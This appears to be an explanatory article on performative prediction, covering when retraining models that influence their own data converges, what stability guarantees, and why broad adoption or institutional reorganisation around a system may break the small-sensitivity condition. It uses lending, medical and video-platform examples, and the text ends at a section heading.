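# Why capable or widely used AI systems may break the small-sensitivity assumption behind performative stability

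## What performative stability guarantees, and the condition it needs

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about predictions that change what they predict. The standard example is a bank that uses a statistical model to estimate each loan applicant's risk of default, then charges applicants with a high estimated risk a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more of these borrowers default than would have at the ordinary rate. When the bank later checks the model against its records, those records include defaults that the model helped cause.

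*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect on repayment from an effect on the applications themselves. Applicants who work out what the model rewards can change their payment patterns or other financial details, and the correlations the bank learned from old records then stop holding. The bank can partly correct for the interest rate by estimating the risk of default separately for each rate it might charge, but strategic applicants are harder to deal with.

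In practice, the bank repeatedly waits for new records, fits a new model to them and deploys it. But each new model brings new interest rates and new reasons for applicants to adapt, so the data may change again, and it is not obvious that the process ever settles.

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast of the economy would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

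### The distribution map and its sensitivity

In the 1954 argument, one number, the forecast, causes another, the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the forecast with a model and the outcome with a population of data. The model's parameters, θ, are in a simple credit model the weights on factors such as income and debts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results when the model with parameters θ is in use.

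Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between two such distributions with the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it is carried. A small change in every borrower can therefore produce the same W₁ as a large change in a few. For example, W₁ is 0.1 if every borrower's debt ratio rises by 0.1, and it is also 0.1 if one borrower in ten switches from repayment, coded 0, to default, coded 1, and nothing else changes.

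The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein-1 distance, per unit change in the model's parameters:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. If ε is zero, every model yields the same data, as in ordinary learning from a fixed data source. The inequality has to hold for every pair of models, so ε is large if the data respond sharply to a change in the model anywhere, even among models the bank never comes close to using.

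The map assumes that a given model always yields the same data, whichever model came before it. It also describes the data only after everyone has finished reacting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this may take hours for drivers who follow a navigation system and years for loan applicants who learn only gradually how a new model works. Finally, the map allows for reactions to the model's exact parameters, although most applicants see only a decision.

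The distribution map is also hard to measure. A researcher would have to deploy many different models and record the data that each one brings about, which is expensive, may be unethical, and yields information only about the models tried. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has done it. Published experiments use invented maps or add an invented response to real data sets. So anyone who wants to know whether ε is small for a real system has to rely on indirect evidence.

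### Stable models and optimal models

Fitting a model means choosing the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on a single record. G(θ) is the model that best fits the data produced while θ is in use. Retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, applies G repeatedly, so θ₁ = G(θ₀), θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on.

A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ. It is then the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining returns it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces. To test for stability, the bank checks whether another model would better fit the data produced by using its current one. To test for optimality, it would have to compare its current model's loss with the loss each other model would have on the data its own use would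 produce.

The bank can test for stability with the records it has. In the procedure Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, it collects data under present conditions, fits a new model, and checks whether that model does better than the one in use. No comparable test for optimality exists, because records gathered under one model generally don't show what would have happened under another. Stability is also a weaker property than optimality. A model whose high interest rates cause the defaults it forecasts may pass the stability test year after year, a state Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. The guarantee covers how well the model fits its data, not whether borrowers or the bank would be better off under a different model.

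### The theorem and why it holds

The central result, Theorem 3.5 in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, needs two properties of the loss besides a limit on ε.

One is smoothness. Each record pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss (the pull is the negative gradient). The smoothness β is the most this pull can change when the record changes by one unit. The formal assumption also limits how much the pull can change when the parameters change, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the theorem using only the limit for changes in the data.

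The loss must also be strongly convex, which means its graph is shaped like a bowl, and γ measures how sharply the sides curve upwards. When γ is large, a slight change in the data moves the best fit only a little, but when γ is close to zero, the same change can move it a long way because the bottom of the bowl is nearly flat.

Under these assumptions retraining obeys

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

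The factor εβ/γ is the stability ratio, ρ. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most ρ.

The proof compares two models the bank might use, θ and θ′. If the bank uses θ′ and refits, it gets G(θ′). This model is at the bottom of the bowl for D(θ′), so the pulls of all the records in D(θ′) cancel out there (assuming the bottom isn't at the edge of the permitted range). If D(θ) then replaces D(θ′) while the model stays at G(θ′), the records move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, by the definition of sensitivity. Each unit of movement changes the pull by at most β, so the remaining pull is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Strong convexity means that in a bowl of curvature γ, a point where the remaining pull has size g is at most g/γ from the bottom. The bottom for D(θ) is G(θ), so G(θ) and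 G(θ′) are at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ apart, which is the inequality above.

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two different models closer together. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged and the distance between them would not shrink. A stable model must also exist. Each round of retraining moves the model at most ρ times as far as the previous round did, so the total distance moved is finite and the models converge to a limit, which retraining leaves unchanged. This result is the Banach fixed-point theorem.

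The number of rounds needed to approach the stable model depends on how far ρ lies below 1. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the initial distance to a thousandth. At ρ = 0.95, the same reduction may take 135 rounds, too many for a bank that must wait several years in each round to see who defaults. The requirement is stricter when the bank fits its models to samples instead of whole distributions. Perdomo and colleagues then prove convergence only for ε below γ/(2β), that is, for ρ below 0.5, and only to a small neighbourhood of the stable model.

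Of the three quantities in ρ, only ε describes the world's response, while the other two depend on the loss function the modeller chooses. Adding a quadratic penalty on large parameters raises γ and so lowers ρ without changing how borrowers behave, but the model then follows the data less closely. The theorem also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply as it stands to neural networks, whose loss is not a convex function of their weights. Later proofs relax some of the requirements, but Lee and Zrnic (2026) still describe the assumptions on loss and sensitivity as "fairly restrictive" in *Partially Performative Prediction*, which itself generalises Theorem 3.5.

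### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The term μX is the coin's own bias, and εθX is its response to the model, which forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. A forecast that leans towards heads makes heads somewhat more likely. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

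If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the best fit to the coin before any model is in use is θ = 0.2. Publishing that forecast raises the coin's bias to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, so retraining gives θ = 0.22. The next round gives 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.222. The stable model solves θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.2222. For this loss β and γ are equal, so ρ = ε, and each round cuts the distance to the stable model to a tenth of what it was.

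| Model in use, θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance of heads when X = 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fitted before use) | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2020 |
| 0.22 (retrained once) | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.2007 |
| 0.2222 (stable) | 0.7222 | 0.7222 | 0.2006 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2000 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, but the model with the lowest loss is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, whose forecasts are off by 0.025. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the existing data "learning" and changing the data to lower the loss "steering". Retraining involves only learning, because each round takes the data as given. It therefore stops at 0.222, and a bank that moved to 0.25 and then retrained would be drawn back toward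 0.222.

In this example little depends on the difference, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that this is so whenever the sensitivity is small. If the loss of any model changes by at most L_z when a record changes by one unit, every stable model lies within

2L_z·ε/γ

of every optimal one. For the coin, with θ confined to the interval from 0 to 1, L_z and γ are both 2, so the bound allows a distance of 0.2, where the actual distance is about 0.028. A small ε therefore does two jobs. It makes retraining converge, and it ensures that the model where retraining ends is close to the best available. As ε grows the bound loosens, and a model can be stable and still a poor choice.

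### At the limit and beyond it

The condition on ρ is tight in the worst case. In Proposition 3.6, Perdomo and colleagues construct a counterexample for each assumption. For the condition on ε, a model forecasts one number, θ, with squared loss, and the outcome is 1 + εθ. Here too ρ equals ε, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, the sequence from zero is 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. With ε = 1, θ rises by one every round and no stable model exists. With ε = 2, the sequence is 0, 1, 3, 7, 15. A stable model exists for ε = 2 at θ = −1, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

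In ordinary machine learning, strong convexity mostly speeds up convergence, but under performative retraining, convergence itself can depend on it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that is linear in θ, where retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever for any ε above zero, however small.

"Tight" means that for every ρ of 1 or more, retraining fails for at least one distribution map, though not necessarily for all of them. Suppose a model estimates only the average of an outcome Y, and its use shifts another recorded feature by 10θ but leaves Y unchanged. The data move ten units for every unit of θ, so with squared loss ρ is 10. Retraining still finds the average of Y in one round and stays there, because the shifted feature doesn't affect the fit. In a lending simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining by small gradient steps also settled at sensitivities above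 the theoretical limit. A ratio above 1 removes the guarantee, but showing that a particular system is unstable also requires evidence about which way its data move and how the fit responds.

If the response has a jump, no finite ε exists. In Example 3.4 of the same paper, a model forecasts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the forecast never matches the outcome. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable model exists, because the continuity that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on is missing. There is still an optimal model, which forecasts one half and is always wrong by one half.

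Such jumps can arise in practice because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of an alarm that flags anyone whose predicted risk exceeds one half. Without help, people's risks range from about 0.38 to about 0.62. Staff help everyone whom the first model flags, and the help prevents the harm. A second model, fitted to the resulting records, predicts that such people will come to no harm and stops flagging them, so the help stops and the harm returns. A third model, fitted to records of people who received no help, would flag them again. Nobody has made a statistical mistake in the narrow sense, because each model fits the data it was given.

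### Sensitivity and deployment shift

Sensitivity concerns the replacement of one model by another, not the introduction of a model where there was none. The deployment shift, W₁(D₀, D(θ)), covers the introduction of a model. It is the distance between D₀, the data before a system is used, and D(θ), the data once it is used. Boeken and colleagues make the same distinction for the average outcome. Their "deployment effect" is the difference in that outcome between using the system and not using it, and their "retraining effect" is the difference between a new version and the old one.

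A small sensitivity supports the claim that retraining will settle down, while a small deployment shift supports the claim that the results of a test before launch still hold afterwards. If the loss changes by at most L_z per unit of change in a record, the average loss after launch can differ from the average loss in the test by at most L_z times the deployment shift. If that shift is large, the test gives no useful bound on the loss after launch.

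Suppose a bank replaces branch interviews with automatic decisions made over the phone within a minute. People who would never have visited a branch now apply, and they ask for different loans. Suppose also that this change is the same whatever the model's parameters, because the speed is what attracts people. Then D(θ) is the same distribution for every θ, so the sensitivity is zero and retraining reaches a stable model in one round. The system meets the sensitivity condition in Theorem 3.5 even though it has greatly changed who applies and what they ask for. But the bank could learn almost nothing about the model's accuracy on the new applicants from its accuracy on the old branch records.

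The data can also shift very little even when ε is infinite. Suppose the response has a small jump, which makes ε infinite, but every model keeps the data within a distance s of the data before launch. Any two of the resulting distributions are then at most 2s apart, and applying the proof above directly to that distance shows that the retrained models are within 2sβ/γ of each other. Retraining may never settle on one model, but the models stay within a small region, and the test from before launch remains roughly valid.

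Medical examples show why the deployment shift deserves separate attention. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between January 2015 and December 2020, which found that most evaluations took place before deployment and hardly any after it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a harm that evaluation before deployment can miss. In its hypothetical case, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients and keeps it for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it. They then die even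 sooner, and the model separates them from the other patients at least as well as before.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the deployment shift will be small in such settings. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a 30 per cent risk suffer the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show, in a setting with two groups of patients and a single treatment, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions. Because the forecast for each group matches the outcome rate both times, the rate has not changed. A model that improves outcomes must therefore be miscalibrated either before or after its introduction. When people adopt a system in order to change something, a deployment shift is part of the purpose, so a guarantee based on data from before deployment will stop holding.

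### Three ways the premise may fail

The small-sensitivity assumption is most plausible for a single model that is only a modest influence among the many causes that shape the data. Three developments make it less plausible.

The adoption share is the fraction of a population, traffic or capital that acts on a system's output. Lee and Zrnic consider the case where only a share of the data responds to the model and the rest comes from a source the model does not affect. They show that the contraction factor in Theorem 3.5 is then multiplied by the responding share. If the people who act on the output are also the only people whose data it changes, the responding share equals the adoption share, and ρ rises as adoption grows. The world may also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and the stable model may change with it.

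Many similar systems may act in one market. An applicant gains little by adapting to one of ten lenders that all judge differently, but has much more reason to adapt if all ten buy the same score, or train similar models on similar records, because each lender then reaches the same decision. The ε of Theorem 3.5 measures how strongly the data respond to a single decision-maker's model. A lender that estimates it by changing its own model while its rivals keep theirs fixed will underestimate how far the data move when all of them change together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions of the theory to several decision-makers who learn at once, but these also reach stable points only under conditions on the loss or on the strength of the response.

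A system may also be capable enough that institutions reorganise around it. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map D stays fixed, so that the same model produces the same data whenever it is used. When an organisation writes new rules, moves staff or changes what it records because of what a system can do, old data no longer describe the situation in which the system works, and the deployment shift is large almost by definition. Whether ε is large is less clear, because it depends on whether the new arrangements respond to the particular version in use, so that each release moves the data again, or only to the existence of systems of this kind.

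## A simulated lender, and what is proved when the condition fails

Nobody has measured a complete distribution map, so the nearest thing to a test of the small-sensitivity condition is a simulation in which researchers specify the map themselves. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 loan applicants from a data set on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. They selected the applicants so that about 45 per cent had defaulted. Ten features describe each applicant, including age, monthly income and the number of open credit lines. The lender fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default.

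Applicants can manipulate three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they hold. Every applicant wants a low predicted risk, but changing a feature carries a penalty that rises with the square of the change. Applicants stop when the penalty for a further change would exceed the benefit. This moves the three features from x to x − εθ, where θ holds the lender's weights on them and a higher ε means that manipulation is easier. Features are measured in standard deviations, so if the lender puts a weight of 0.5 on the number of open credit lines, each applicant lowers that number by 0.005 standard deviations when ε is 0.01. Perdomo and colleagues also ran the simulation with ε = 80, where the same weight would require a shift of 40 standard deviations, far more than any real applicant could manage.

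The ε in this rule is also the sensitivity, because changing the model's weights from θ to θ′ moves each applicant by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. The simulation includes strategic applicants, but whether an applicant defaults never changes, so it leaves out the effect of interest rates on repayment.

Theorem 3.5 guarantees convergence when ε is below γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the logistic loss, which sets γ to 1000/n, or about 0.054 for 18,357 applicants. By their formula, β is at least 2, so the limit on ε is at most about 0.027. With ten features of unit variance, β is about 2.55 and the limit is about 0.021. Of the values they tried, only ε = 0.01 met the condition. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones.

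The gap between proof and behaviour is clearest in the runs that update the model by single gradient steps. Convergence there is proved only under a stricter limit on ε, at most about 0.007 with these numbers. No run met this limit, yet those with small ε converged. In a smaller version with two features, Perdomo and colleagues plotted the model's path and found that it swung back and forth without settling at a large ε. The condition is therefore sufficient but conservative. The simulation cannot show how conservative it is for real lenders, because its applicants all respond in the same smooth way, which the researchers chose.

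Some of the slack arises because the theorem requires a curvature of γ in the loss of every record. The logistic loss of one applicant is flat in any direction that leaves that applicant's weighted sum unchanged, so only the penalty's 0.054 counts. However, the proof needs only the average loss to be curved. Averaged over thousands of applicants who differ from each other, the logistic loss adds curvature of its own, up to about 0.25 along each feature when the predictions are near one half, so the true safety margin can be several times the stated one.

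### Loosening the condition

Distance between parameters is a poor way to compare neural networks. Two networks with very different weights can make identical predictions, and applicants who see only the predictions would react identically to both. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel therefore measure sensitivity by how far the data move per unit of change in the predictions. Their convergence result still requires the response to be weak. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues consider this work and a 2025 paper by Khorsandi and colleagues real improvements to the guarantee, but add that stable models remained poorly understood for ρ of 1 or more.

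A lender can also lower ρ by penalizing large weights more heavily. In the simulation, with β taken as 2, an ε of 1 would require γ to exceed 2, about 37 times the value Perdomo and colleagues used. A penalty that strong pulls the weights towards zero, and retraining then settles on a different model. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such a penalty can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

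Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out exactly how far the solution moves in a simple case. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and visitors then watch them for longer. Suppose the average watch time of a video is s + κf. Here f is the platform's prediction, κ is the strength of the feedback, and s is the part of the watch time that comes from the video itself, which Hardt calls the stable signal. If the platform refits by least squares with a penalty of strength δ on the squared prediction, each round gives

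f_new = (s + κ f_old) / (1 + δ).

Retraining converges whenever |κ| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty δ makes it converge however strong the feedback is. It converges to s/(1 + δ − κ), whereas the prediction that would match the watch time it causes is s/(1 − κ). The table uses s = 1.

| Feedback κ | Penalty δ | Factor by which each round multiplies the error | Prediction where retraining ends | Watch time under that prediction |
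|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | does not settle | grows without limit |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

With κ = 2 and no penalty, the predictions are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, the sequence from the counterexample to Theorem 3.5. With a penalty of 2, they are 0, 0.33, 0.56 and so on, converging to 1. But the watch time at that limit is 3, so the platform keeps predicting a third of what it observes for as long as the penalty remains.

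Hardt shows that the platform can calculate the original stable prediction from two rounds of retraining. In the sequence above, the prediction changes by 0.333 and then by 0.222. Each change is κ/(1 + δ) times the one before, so the platform can infer from the ratio of two thirds that κ is 2. It can then compute that s is 1 and the stable prediction is −1.

Ordinary retraining moves away from the stable value of −1 after the slightest error. Whenever κ exceeds 1, s/(1 − κ) also has the opposite sign to s, so the stable model ranks the best videos last. The penalised model ranks the videos correctly although its predictions are wrong, so Hardt's claim for retraining is about the ranking. If only the ranking matters, the platform can drop the penalty and rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this works for positive feedback of any strength, though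 more slowly as the feedback grows. If nine tenths of a click comes from the video's position and one tenth from its quality, the error shrinks by a tenth per round, so reducing it tenfold takes about 22 rounds.

Even the order is guaranteed to be right only if the feedback is equally strong for all videos. Suppose δ is 0.5, one video has s = 1 and κ = 0.5, and another has s = 0.8 and κ = 0.9. Retraining with the penalty settles on a prediction of 1 for the first and 1.33 for the second, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt also assumes that the average outcome, or for yes-or-no outcomes its log-odds or a similar transform, changes linearly with the prediction. The response of applicants who game a credit score may not be linear, and a response with a jump never is. Under these assumptions, the result holds even if the mix of videos people watch changes arbitrarily from round to round,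 because the best prediction for each video depends only on its average watch time.

The same algebra describes language models that developers train partly on text from earlier models. If the latest model generates a share λ of each new training set and the rest comes from a fixed source of real text, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real text by λ. Even when 90% of the text is generated, the distance falls by 10% per round. The distance falls more slowly if developers keep all the old text and add equal amounts of real and generated text each round. It is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds. Both calculations assume that each model reproduces its training data perfectly.

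### How hard it is to find a stable model

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists however large ε is, provided the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the range of the parameters is bounded. Retraining can fail to find it, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that no other efficient method is likely to work in general, because finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete for ρ just above 1.

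PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The defining problem is set in a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one way in and one way out. A traveller at the start of a route has to find its end, which must exist. Following the streets works, but the route may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Another example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and few computer scientists expect one, though there is no proof that none exists.

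Finding a stable model can be hard even when the loss is simple and ρ is at most slightly above 1. In the construction by Anagnostides and colleagues, every parameter lies between 0 and 1, the outcome is a single point z, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and z. For this loss, ρ equals the sensitivity. They start from a problem already known to be hard. Given a linear rule F, where −F(θ) pushes each parameter up or down, find a θ at which every push is either zero or directed against a limit of the range. They then set z = θ − cF(θ), with a small c. The best fit to z is the point in the range closest to it. That point is θ itself exactly when θ solves the hard problem, so finding a stable model also solves that problem. Since c is small, z stays close to θ, and ρ is at most 1 + c.

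The value of ρ at which the problem becomes hard depends on the accuracy required. If an error of 0.001 is acceptable, on the measure of stability that Anagnostides and colleagues use, the problem is already hard when ρ is allowed to reach about 1.07. They also give an efficient algorithm for values much closer to 1, where ρ − 1 is of the order of the fourth power of the permitted error. In that range, retraining can fail while their algorithm succeeds. For larger ρ, they prove that any method that learns about the system only by refitting models to the data needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. This second hardness result does not depend on any assumption about PPAD.

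A worst-case result concerns the hardest problems in a family, and a particular lender's problem may be easy. With one parameter and a continuous response, a lender can find a stable model by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie. Hardt's platform can compute its stable predictions from two rounds even when κ is 2, because its predictions are unbounded and the stable ones solve a set of linear equations. In the hard cases the response is also linear, but the lender must work out which parameters end up at a limit of their range, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The hardness result means that no general method for finding a single stable model is likely to work for every response once ρ exceeds 1, but it doesn't show how a deployed system will behave.

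### Choosing among models at random

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by replacing the single model with a collection of models. The institution draws one at random for each prediction, and the person concerned responds to the model drawn. The collection is a stable mixture if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the resulting records combined.

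To find such a mixture they use online learning, where a learner chooses a model in each round, sees a record, and incurs a loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same records. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round falls towards zero whatever the records are, even if an opponent picks each record after seeing the model. Several such algorithms have long existed for convex losses, including gradient descent with shrinking steps.

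Farina and Perdomo prove that if a no-regret algorithm produces the models θ₁, …, θ_T, the uniform mixture of these models is stable up to an error of Regret_T/T, on average over the records drawn. This holds for any distribution map, even one with jumps.

The argument compares the mixture with an arbitrary rival model θ*. Since the mixture uses each of the T models equally often, its average loss exceeds the rival's by

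(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ*)], with z drawn from D(θ_t) in round t.

The learner did not see these expected values, only one record per round, z_t, drawn from D(θ_t). On these records, its total loss exceeded the rival's by at most Regret_T, because a no-regret algorithm guarantees this for every sequence of records. The learner fixed θ_t before z_t was drawn, so given everything that happened earlier, the observed difference between its loss and the rival's equals the expected difference on average. The deviations between the two therefore average to zero (they form a martingale difference sequence), and the mixture's excess loss is at most Regret_T/T. The proof assumes nothing about how D(θ_t) relates to D(θ_{t−1}), so the regret bound would hold even if an adversary chose each distribution afresh.

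We can check this on the example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so that retraining alternates between 1 and 0. If the learner starts at 0 and then forecasts the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. Half of the outcomes are 1, so the best constant forecast in hindsight is one half, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture of the first 8 forecasts has an error that exceeds this by 0.235. The excess falls to 0.025 for the first 100 forecasts and 0.003 for the first 1,000.

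The theorem does not cover ordinary retraining, which fits only the latest data. Its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 and are always wrong by 1, so a mixture of them does worse than the constant forecast by 0.75, however many rounds pass. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. This explanation applies to a bank only if the bank learns from its whole history or changes its model in ever smaller steps. They also extend the theorem to data that depend on all earlier models, where it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better, over the whole period, on the records that actually arose.

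In the example, the mixture becomes stable while the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1, the largest change possible. This kind of stability doesn't limit how far the world moves from one round to the next, or how far it has moved from its state before deployment.

A stable solution need not have low loss either. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with cases in which the stable solutions have the highest possible loss. Suppose a bank sets its loan terms according to its forecast, and those terms make borrowers default with exactly the forecast probability. Then every forecast from 0 to 1 is the best fit to the data it produces, so every forecast is stable. A forecast of one half has the largest average squared error, 0.25. A forecast of certain default has no error, so it is optimal as well as stable, and every borrower defaults.

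Randomness also has a drawback in lending, since two identical applicants may draw different models and receive different terms. The theorem allows any response to the model, but it still depends on the loss. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), contains a counterexample with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest when the model is far from the outcome. Suppose z always equals θ, and θ lies between 0 and 1. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data. For any mixture of models, one of the two extreme models, 0 or 1, would have had a loss at least 0.25 lower, so not even an approximately stable mixture exists. The guarantee of stability for any response therefore does not automatically extend to neural networks.

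### The number of deployments

The no-regret method needs many rounds, each with a new model. Farina and Perdomo's bound on the error after T rounds of gradient descent on a convex loss is 1.5·GR/√T, where G limits the size of the gradient and R is the width of the permitted range of parameters. If G and R are both 1, the bound falls to 0.01 after 22,500 rounds. If the loss is strongly convex, the error falls much faster, almost in proportion to 1/T, but the method still needs hundreds or thousands of new models. As Farina and Perdomo remark in the second paper, a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

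The newer method needs about d·log(1/τ) deployments, up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted error. After each deployment, the institution estimates the average gradient of the loss on the data that the model has produced. It uses this estimate to rule out part of the parameter range, then deploys its next model from what is left. After the last deployment, it calculates a probability for each model tried. For a credit model with ten weights and a permitted error of 0.01, d·log(1/τ) is about 46.

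The paper also proves that, for errors of 1/d or less, no method can do substantially better against every possible response. The number of deployments needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it is manageable for scoring formulas with a few dozen weights but runs to millions for a model with a million parameters.

The paper also shows that if ρ is at most 1, the institution can replace the mixture that this method finds with a single model whose parameters are the average of the parameters in the mixture, and that model is itself approximately stable. This includes ρ = 1, where Theorem 3.5 gives no guarantee. In the earlier counterexample at ρ = 1, the forecast rises by one every round forever. That does not contradict this result, because the method requires parameters with a bounded range, and within such a range the forecast would rise to the upper end and stay there.

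### Coverage guarantees at a stable model

A lender may want to know how far to trust a prediction, as well as whether retraining will settle. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. It determines how large these sets should be by checking the model against records held back from training. The guarantee holds if new cases come from the same source as those records, and a model that changes its data breaks that assumption.

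In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask what can be guaranteed on the data that a performatively stable model produces. They measure sensitivity by a number L, the most the data distribution can change per unit of change in the model. They measure the change in the distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance suits their purpose because it limits how much the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome can change.

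The paper proves that when L is 1 or more, no method using a finite number of records can guarantee both the stated coverage and informative sets in every system with that L. The proof compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, the probability of default is e above the forecast, up to a maximum of 1 − e. In the other, it is e below the forecast, down to a minimum of e. For any forecast, the two probabilities differ by at most 2e, and for any fixed number of records, some e is too small to detect. But retraining pushes the forecast up to 1 − e in the first world and down to e in the second, so at the stable model almost everyone defaults or almost nobody does. A set that is safe in both worlds must contain both outcomes, so it tells the lender nothing.

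When L is below 1 the guarantee is possible, but the number of records it needs grows as 1/(1 − L)². Compared with a system without feedback, that is 4 times as many at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example shows where the factor comes from. The stable model is μ/(1 − ε), so any error in estimating the coin's own bias μ is multiplied by 1/(1 − ε) in the stable model, and offsetting a tenfold increase in error takes a hundred times the data.

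This means strong feedback has a drawback even where retraining still converges. The result also applies only once the model is near the stable one. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that a lender whose model is still a distance η from the stable one loses at most L·η in coverage, beyond the usual sampling error.

In their lending example, a bank grants loans to everyone with a score above a cutoff, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of default by λ. Moving the cutoff slightly affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old cutoff and the new one. If the density of scores never exceeds B, L is at most λB, which is 0.4 when λ = 0.2 and B = 2. Farina and Perdomo write that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on a threshold, but this example shows that the claim is too broad. Although an individual applicant's treatment jumps at the cutoff, the data on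 the whole population change smoothly as long as the scores are spread out. The map jumps only if many people have exactly the same score or if everyone shares a single outcome.

The preprint is new, and its tests use invented or partly invented data. Its L is a different quantity from ε or ρ, and it depends on how one measures the distance between two models. If the bank states its cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the density B falls to a hundredth of its value and L falls with it, although no applicant behaves differently. The stability ratio ρ doesn't have this problem, because a change of units alters ε, β and γ in ways that cancel. An estimate of L from a real system would therefore mean little without the distance measure used, and an L below 1 would not show that ρ is below 1.

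## Route guidance followed by many drivers

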